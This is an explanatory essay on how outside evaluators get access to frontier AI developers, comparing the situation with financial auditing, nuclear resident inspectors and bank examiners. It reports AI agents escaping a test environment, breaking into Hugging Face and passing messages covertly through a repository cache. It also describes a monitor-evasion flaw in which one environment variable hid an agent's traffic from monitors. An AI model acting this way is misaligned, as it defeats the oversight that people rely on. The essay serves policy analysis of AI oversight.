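# How inspectors in other industries get access, and what that suggests for evaluating frontier AI

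## What inspectors can see elsewhere, and what AI evaluators can see now

In many industries, outside inspectors check companies. Bank examiners read loan files, nuclear inspectors walk through power stations, and financial auditors compare a company's accounts with its invoices and bank statements. In the older industries, the law usually sets many of the terms, including who may come in and what a company risks by keeping them out. On-site inspection is common, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing.

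AI has no access arrangements as settled as these. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test those models or examine the developer's safety practices, and they mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

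The terms of access became a public dispute in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders wanted to know what had gone wrong inside OpenAI, but no inspector had a standing right to investigate.

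### The parts of an access regime

An access regime is the set of rules on what an inspector may see, how the inspector gets to see it, who must keep it secret, and what happens if the company refuses. Regimes that seem similar can differ a lot in these rules, so it helps to compare them one rule at a time.

Inspectors differ in who appoints them and what they may examine. A bank examiner works for the regulator, while the auditor of a company's accounts works for a private firm that the company pays, so the auditor risks losing a client. Inspectors may be allowed to examine records, premises, staff, or the product itself, and none of these is a good substitute for another. Records contain only what the company chose to write down, whereas an engineer can describe a problem that nobody recorded. A test of the finished product may reveal very little about how carelessly the company made it.

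A company with two weeks' notice of an inspection can tidy up first. A food hygiene inspector can walk into a restaurant unannounced, while an annual audit follows a schedule both sides know.

Inspectors also learn things that the company would rather keep from its rivals, so regimes impose some duty of confidentiality on them. Sometimes the company is bound too. An American bank regulator's conclusions about a bank are "confidential supervisory information", which the bank may not freely disclose either. Regimes decide separately whether to publish inspectors' findings. Shareholders can read an auditor's opinion, for example, but depositors cannot see a bank examiner's report.

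The consequence of a refusal probably matters most, because it determines how effective the other rules are. An auditor who cannot get the evidence faces a scope limitation and can decline to give a clean opinion, which investors will notice. A regulator can often go further and penalise the company. An inspector who can only ask again is in a weak position on the other rules too.

### What a test of the model leaves out

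Developers train a model over weeks or months and save versions of it, called checkpoints, along the way. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. In the usual outside evaluation, the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint through an API, often shortly before release, and the evaluator sends it questions and tasks and studies the answers. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have sometimes offered more than the commercial product this way, including internal models and versions that lack the usual refusals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside tests as a protection against blind spots and as added evidence for the company's safety claims.

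A test of this kind can provide useful evidence of what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice with dangerous biology. But it takes time, and evaluators seldom get much. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, NPR reported, and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said evaluators are rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power.

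The larger problem is that an API gives evaluators access to the model but not to the company, and more time would not fix that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint falls short. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before its public release. Second, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs its agents. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

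Apollo is an evaluator and would gain work from the change it recommends, so it is fair to discount its view somewhat. The Hugging Face incident still supports that view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a software repository that OpenAI ran internally, by creating directories in its cache. An evaluator who sends prompts through an API and reads the replies could not have seen that repository or known whether anyone at OpenAI was watching it.

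Outside tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that researchers can conclude little from results beyond the settings in which they obtained them. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

### METR's two visits

The alternative is to embed evaluators within the developer, usually in its offices, with access meant to resemble an employee's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, tried this twice in 2026.

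In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (deliberately attacking) some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents for harmful behaviour. The exercise revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues count it as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and as evidence that such assessments are feasible and worthwhile. One person testing some of one company's monitors is limited evidence that they are worthwhile, but finding previously unknown faults is about the best result a pilot could have produced.

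At about the same time, METR ran a wider and shallower exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that developed them.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned on two days. It invited the team back twice, once to clear up questions about how it had put the datasets together and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts, after the team had pointed out gaps. The evaluators ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

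METR described the limits of its work. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. There were so many long transcripts that the team used AI agents for much of the analysis, though it said they were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to the company included over 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

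METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assurance is meaningful because METR was free to say that OpenAI had redacted something important.

A footnote in the same report is more troubling than any of the redactions. METR wrote that it was conscious during the work that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt that. METR deserves credit for admitting to the pressure, which arises because an evaluator who visits by invitation, unlike a bank examiner, has to think about being invited back.

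### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, his reason was that outsiders need such evaluators to verify that developers follow their own stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic soon announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture.

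"Employee-like" access has no agreed definition. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean access to systems, staff and non-public information comparable to what the developer gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (who work on getting models to act as people intend). This standard is demanding because such employees can read internal discussions, ask colleagues questions, and follow up anything odd without negotiating access again.

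Later that month, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House document that contained a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that pledge while giving far less than Altman had offered. That difference became important in November, when OpenAI referred to the document in explaining its new programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's explanation.

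### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with quite different jobs: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo has the longest stated stay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over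 six weeks, from early December 2026 to mid-January 2027. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

The access goes well beyond an API, but it is limited by who decides what assessors receive. OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors may receive a range of access, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the researchers responsible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

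OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

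The terms are strictest for conversations with employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains. To publish what it learns from employees, Apollo needs either independent evidence or a formal attestation from OpenAI, meaning the company's own confirmation of the point. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. No assessor can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

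Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about its results on internal-only models. Outsiders cannot test those models themselves, so this seems a bigger concession than the redactions. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access there. Its only other recourse is to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

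Critics compared these arrangements with what Altman had said. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. The sharpest comments came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. The three had reason to think badly of OpenAI after being fired, but they also knew from the inside how such collaborations worked.

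The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees, writing that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. METR's experience also supports the critics. Its paper *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers for evidence on their internal incidents, on whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and on how much AI is speeding up their research. So far, METR has had access to one training run and has a preliminary agreement on a second study of monitoring. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

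It is harder to say whether the terms are bad in themselves. Vetting visitors and redacting trade secrets are normal precautions, and even advocates of embedded evaluators accept some version of both. The limits on talking to staff and the lack of Slack access look worse, because outsiders learn what nobody thought to write down mainly by hearing colleagues talk. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That may be the bigger omission, and such checks were Amodei's reason for wanting evaluators inside.

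OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That could well happen, but the decision is OpenAI's. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### Where to look for a model

People who want firmer terms than these have looked to other industries, and they disagree about which one to copy.

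Some would give AI evaluators the powers of a financial auditor, who has a legal right to the company's records and to explanations from its staff. Others prefer something like a bank examiner or resident nuclear inspector, a public official who works inside the firm all year and learns how it operates. If AI were regulated like medicines, a regulator would keep a model off the market until the developer had produced evidence that it was safe enough. Aviation regulators use delegation, authorising the manufacturer's own engineers to make official findings because they are thought to know the aircraft best. Arms control inspectors work under managed access, accepting that equipment may be covered or that they may see only a sample of rooms, as long as they can still answer the question they were sent to investigate.

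There are also sceptics, who doubt that rules made for banks, drugs, aircraft or warheads will carry over to AI at all.

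## The case for auditors with a legal right to company records

An AI evaluator whom a developer turns away can ask again or complain in public, whereas the auditor of a British company has a statutory right to see its records. One group of reformers thinks frontier AI needs auditors too, and has described in some detail what those auditors would do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private organisations, commercial or nonprofit, audit frontier AI developers under public oversight. The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. For both, they would see non-public information, including internal documents.

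Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors mostly for practical reasons. Governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models, and they adapt slowly when the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues would also rather not concentrate power over AI in government, which will already make and enforce the rules. But they fear that private auditing would turn into "compliance theater" if nobody watched the auditors, so they propose that public authorities accredit auditors, set minimum standards of independence, and penalise careless work. The paper has nearly 50 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect to get some of the auditing work.

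Company accounts are already audited in roughly this way. British law gives auditors a right of access to company records, which goes further than Brundage and colleagues propose. They would set out access mainly in agreements between auditor and developer, with independent mediation when the two disagree.

### How a financial auditor gets evidence

The *Companies Act 2006* requires British companies to have an audit every year unless they qualify for an exemption, for example by being small or dormant. Even in a small company, members who hold 10% of the shares can insist on an audit. So the directors of most larger companies cannot choose to go without one.

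Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives the auditor "a right of access at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers (the invoices, receipts and other papers behind each entry). The auditor can also demand whatever information or explanations "he thinks necessary" for the audit, whereas OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to grant.

Many people have to answer the auditor's questions. *Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*, the part of a 2004 law that contained an earlier version of the right, lists officers, employees, subsidiaries and anyone who holds the company's books. The duty extends to people who held such a position at the time in question and have since left. With a right like that, an evaluator could have demanded answers from the three safety researchers OpenAI fired. Prosecutors cannot use people's answers against them, except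 in a case about misleading or obstructing the auditor, and nobody has to disclose legally privileged information.

Under section 500, an auditor can require a parent company to get information from its subsidiaries abroad, where British law may not reach, and the parent must take every step reasonably open to it. Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead an auditor on a material point, punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is a lesser offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable.

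If auditors cannot get all the information they need, section 498 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires them to say so in their report. Under section 495, the report goes to the company's members, in practice its shareholders, and a public company must put it before a general meeting, so the directors cannot hide a refusal to provide information.

AI evaluators often work on very different terms from company auditors. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the resulting post. METR rightly disclosed these terms at the top of the post, but shareholders would put little trust in an auditor's report that the company's communications team had to approve.

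American law relies less on a right to ask questions. It requires listed companies to file audited accounts. Section 303 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also forbids their officers and directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere.

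The same act created an inspector of the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before then, American audit firms had largely reviewed one another. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine firms or revoke the registration they need to audit listed companies. For years, however, it could not inspect firms in China.

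Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Today nobody has the job of reviewing METR's or Apollo's working papers. That may not matter much while a few well-known nonprofits do most of the work, but it would matter a great deal if dozens of firms competed to audit the same five or six developers.

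### What a refusal costs

Financial auditors give an unqualified or "clean" opinion when they have enough evidence that the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to sway a reader's decisions. A scope limitation means they can't get enough of that evidence. If the possible error is material but confined to one part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer, declining to give any opinion. International auditing standards and the PCAOB's rules both take roughly this approach.

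Suppose a British group reports £100 million in cash, of which £40 million is in the bank account of a subsidiary in Singapore. The auditor wants a bank confirmation, which is a letter asking the bank to report the balance directly to the auditor so that the company cannot alter the reply. The directors refuse to allow the letter, saying that they are in delicate talks with the bank.

The auditor first asks for evidence of those talks and considers whether the refusal itself makes fraud more likely. The auditor then looks for another way to establish the balance. The subsidiary's own copies of its bank statements are weak evidence, because somebody could have forged them. The auditor might ask to watch an employee log in to the account, or trace large payments into and out of it after the year's end. Since the subsidiary is abroad, the auditor can also require the British parent to obtain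 the subsidiary's records.

If none of this produces enough evidence, the auditor asks the board members who oversee the audit to lift the restriction. If they back the directors, the auditor has to judge how much of the group's accounts is in doubt. If the subsidiary did little but hold spare cash, a qualified opinion might be enough. But if the £40 million supposedly came from customers, the group's sales and profits are in doubt too, and perhaps its ability to repay its loans. The auditor must then resign, if that is practicable and lawful, or issue a disclaimer. The auditor will also state in the report that they did not get all the necessary information.

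The auditor has not searched an office or seized a document. Refusing access harms the company because of how others respond to the audit report. Lenders often make a clean audit opinion a condition of a loan and may demand repayment without one. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept an opinion with a scope limitation as meeting a listed company's duty to file audited accounts. Most directors would rather let the auditor write to the company's bank than face these consequences.

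Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an "adverse inference" when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the accounting standards as precedent. Those standards are milder. An auditor who issues a disclaimer because nobody has shown that a company's £40 million is there has not concluded that the money is missing. The milder rule also seems better for AI, because a developer may have a decent reason to protect a trade secret, and a verdict of "we could not tell" is damaging enough if readers care about it.

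Apollo's right to report that OpenAI has refused an attestation is close to a scope limitation in a financial audit, and its two reports will also list the questions it could not assess. But no lender or stock exchange is waiting for a clean opinion from Apollo, so OpenAI would lose some reputation by refusing and probably little else. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to create demand for such opinions. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Either would give a developer something to lose by refusing, though a very rich developer might accept losing a few contracts.

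### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much they have checked. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss |
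|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, with chains of thought and the option of switching off safety filters; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company used its computing power; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
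| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision; relevant internal communications | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent teams with full access; inspections at short notice; physical tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

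The paper estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Its authors call these estimates very uncertain, but the sums are small for a frontier developer. Feasibility is a bigger obstacle, because in January 2026 AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 impossible. The paper therefore recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

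METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1 work. METR had API access to the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chains of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's November pilots come closer to AAL-2. Apollo has four months, which is long enough, and will see training data, monitoring records and some unreleased models. But an AAL-2 auditor would also read records of how the company makes decisions and interview staff across several departments to learn whether it works as those records describe. According to the paper, a typical AAL-2 conclusion is that the developer followed its own release procedure, but none of the four pilots sets out to check this.

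The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A developer has many models at once, such as internal research versions, previews for partners and models adapted for particular customers. An auditor could correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled and miss a more dangerous model that only employees use. Financial auditors face the same problem with corporate groups, which is why the law lets them pursue information from subsidiaries.

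### Checking what the developer claims

A company's directors state what it earned and owns, and a financial auditor checks their statement. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work in a similar way. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes assessments that centre on stated claims and end in a public report.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI puts the idea into practice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms, which turn Apollo's four questions about subversion into claims Apollo can test. One is that training did not incentivise subversion, and another is that models have not attempted it during internal use. API access would help little in testing either. In a separate post on what it calls training-run assessments, Apollo Research lists evidence an outsider might examine, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards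 used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

A written claim gives the evaluator a specific question to test and commits the developer to an answer that might later prove false. Organisations with different interests accept at least part of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes "confirmatory assessments", which examine how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. OpenAI argued in May 2026 that an evaluation report should specify the claim it tests and give evidence that the result is valid. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks the science is too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe, but that they can verify companies' claims about capabilities and safety.

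According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. This is a weakness because someone has to choose the claims, and a developer could be honest about four but leave out an embarrassing fifth. Company directors have less room to do this because they cannot publish a list of assets and leave out the debts.

### What counts as a correct statement

Directors cannot leave out the debts because an accounting standard sets out what they must include and how to measure it. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription and counts all the money as this year's revenue. The standard generally requires it to spread the revenue over the three years, so the auditor can show that the figure is wrong. When auditors and directors disagree about hard cases, they argue about how to interpret the same standard.

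Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. They would assemble them from regulation, international standards, good industry practice and the companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. Each of these sources has problems. In the paper's comparison, company policies and the new laws in California and New York only partly cover intentional misuse and unintended behaviour by models. The two state laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

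Companies' own commitments are the easiest standard for auditors to use, but also the easiest to abuse, because the simplest way for a developer to pass is to promise less. A company that pledges to "take appropriate measures" can hardly fail, while one that pledges to monitor every internal agent may well fail and look worse. Accounting standards prevent this by applying the same rules to every company.

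The lack of a standard matters more for some claims than for others. Access to records and staff would settle most questions about what happened, such as whether a developer ran a certain test before release, whether its monitors cover all its internal agents, or whether a senior manager overruled the safety team. Access would not settle whether a model is safe enough to release, because people have not agreed how hard an evaluator must try to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it, or how much help to a would-be poisoner is too much.

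The measurements are unreliable too. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and co-wrote the paper, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Evaluating several interacting agents instead of a single model adds more sources of variation, she said, and "it's a mess". Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

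The accounting precedent fits one half of the job well, which is checking whether developers do what they claim to do. Outsiders mostly cannot tell today, but auditors with strong rights to records and staff could, and they could start before anyone agrees on a standard of safety. Until then, they could not certify a model as safe the way they certify accounts. Accounting standards took decades to develop, and AI developers release new models every few months.

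### What the public would take an audit to mean

Even in accounting, people expect more from an audit than auditors promise. Auditors check samples rather than every transaction, and they promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Many people believe a clean opinion guarantees there was no fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap, and it becomes obvious when a company collapses soon after a clean audit, as the German payments firm Wirecard did.

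The gap would probably be wider for AI. A company's accounts describe a year that has ended, but people who ask whether a model is safe want to know what it will do next. The developer may also give the model a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when any of them changes. They also want auditors to state the assurance level in every report.

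Both are good ideas, but they only work if people read past the headline. "OpenAI passes safety audit" could accurately summarize an AAL-1 report for which the auditors took the company's word on most things and could not have detected a deliberate lie. The paper acknowledges that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants call a limited-assurance check of a company's accounts a "review", and AI evaluators would do well to use the same word.

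## The case for supervisors stationed inside the company

An auditor's findings start to go out of date when the auditor leaves, and at a frontier developer they can be stale within weeks. Some reformers therefore want inspectors to stay, and they usually point to American nuclear power stations and the largest American banks, where government inspectors have desks on site and come in most working days. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raised the idea for AI early on, suggesting that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

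Peter Wills makes a legal argument for supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He defines supervision as giving public servants strong powers to gather information and wide discretion over what to do with it. Because officials can misuse discretion, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation could work, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI qualifies. The technology changes too quickly for detailed rules, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a government could learn about them now and put off strict rules until it knows more.

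In a shorter piece, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how this would work. The law would require developers to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would begin with regular reports from the company, and could then ask for more documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

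Two Wharton School professors argued in a 2026 opinion article that bank supervision is the best model for overseeing the leading AI companies. A hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), quotes the article without naming the professors, but they are almost certainly Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, whose paper *Supervising Risk* appeared the same year. They wrote that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and "too dynamic for one-time approval". They suggested a new AI supervisor that industry fees could fund. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from politics.

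Charnock and colleagues also want a continuous presence, but they would staff it with private evaluators whom the developer admits by contract. Wills's supervisors could stop a release that worried them, whereas private evaluators would have to persuade the company's managers or board, or publish their concerns and hope that someone else acted.

In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett argues for regulators who have broad rights to information, monitor each company all the time and get to know it well. He thinks this matters more than whether they sit in the company's offices, which he says gets too much attention. METR's pilot at Anthropic shows why knowing the company is valuable. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors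 ignored it. It called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put its first resident inspectors into American nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and now keeps at least two at each plant. Its regulations (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.70) require the operator to open its records, premises and activities to inspection. The operator must also provide a rent-free office on the site, with convenient access to the plant, where the inspectors can't be watched or overheard.

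A nuclear plant must give NRC inspectors immediate, unfettered access equivalent to a regular employee's once they have shown identification and met its security, radiation and safety requirements. Staff may not tell one another that an inspector is on site unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC has therefore had a workable definition of "employee-like access" for decades. At an AI developer, equivalent access would depend more on accounts and permissions than on physical entry.

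A resident inspector usually starts the day by reviewing the control-room logs and the faults staff have reported since the day before. The inspector then attends the managers' daily planning meeting and chooses some things to check in person. The inspector might watch a crew test an emergency diesel generator, or follow a pipe through the plant to see whether the valves are set as the drawings show. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to cover subjects such as fire protection. The NRC grades most findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance up to red, and inspects plants with worse results more heavily. The operator still runs the plant and remains responsible for its safety.

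Much of this routine could carry over to AI. An embedded evaluator could read the overnight alerts from the systems that monitor internal agents, attend the meeting where staff decide what to do about them, and pick a few transcripts to follow up. Nobody would have to design a special test, and the evaluator would soon learn which alerts the staff tend to ignore.

Residents can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining at that spot. The damage had built up over several years while NRC residents worked at the site. The NRC's own review concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. Its inspectors had enough access but did not realise what the signs meant.

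A government can also weaken an inspection programme without changing the inspectors' legal rights, for example by employing fewer inspectors to use them. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to reorganise, with job cuts, and to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators.

### Examiners at banks

The law gives bank examiners even broader powers. Section 481 of Title 12 of the United States Code, which covers national banks, lets an examiner thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates these banks. Unlike a financial auditor, an examiner can ask about matters unrelated to the accounts, such as a product the bank has not launched or a manager who seems unable to do the job.

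The OCC keeps examiners on site continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, describes their work in *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"* (2026), a column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. They meet staff and managers, read internal documents, follow daily operations, and judge how well the bank's leaders manage risk instead of just checking that the paperwork is complete. Hughes wants a team like this at every frontier developer. The teams would also test whether employees could override or shut down a model in emergencies that the company had not seen in advance.

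Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes supervision as risk management shared between the bank and the government. The bank keeps control of its everyday risks, so examiners do not take over its job, while the government cannot give up control of whatever risk remains.

American regulators rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether they can pay what they owe on time) and exposure to market changes. Large bank groups have a separate rating system. A bad rating can hold up a merger or raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance.

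Suppose examiners find that a bank has no convincing plan for a sudden rush of withdrawals. They write this up as a "matter requiring attention" and set a date for the bank to fix it. The bank's board replies with a plan, and the examiners later check whether the bank has carried it out. If it has not, the regulator can lower its rating, negotiate a written agreement or issue a formal order. In serious cases, it can fine the bank or remove its officers.

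Most matters never get that far. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard professor who used to oversee bank supervision as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but banks usually comply.

Bank supervisors did not always have these intermediate penalties. After Congress set up the OCC in 1863, its main penalty was closing a bank, which it could do only if the bank had broken the law. Closure was too drastic for small breaches, and an imprudent bank that obeyed the law could ignore the examiner's advice. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI supervisor that could only revoke licences would have the OCC's old problem, because nobody would expect it to shut down OpenAI over a badly configured monitor. The other powers Wills describes, to delay a release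 or require a change, seem more useful.

### Does supervision make banks safer?

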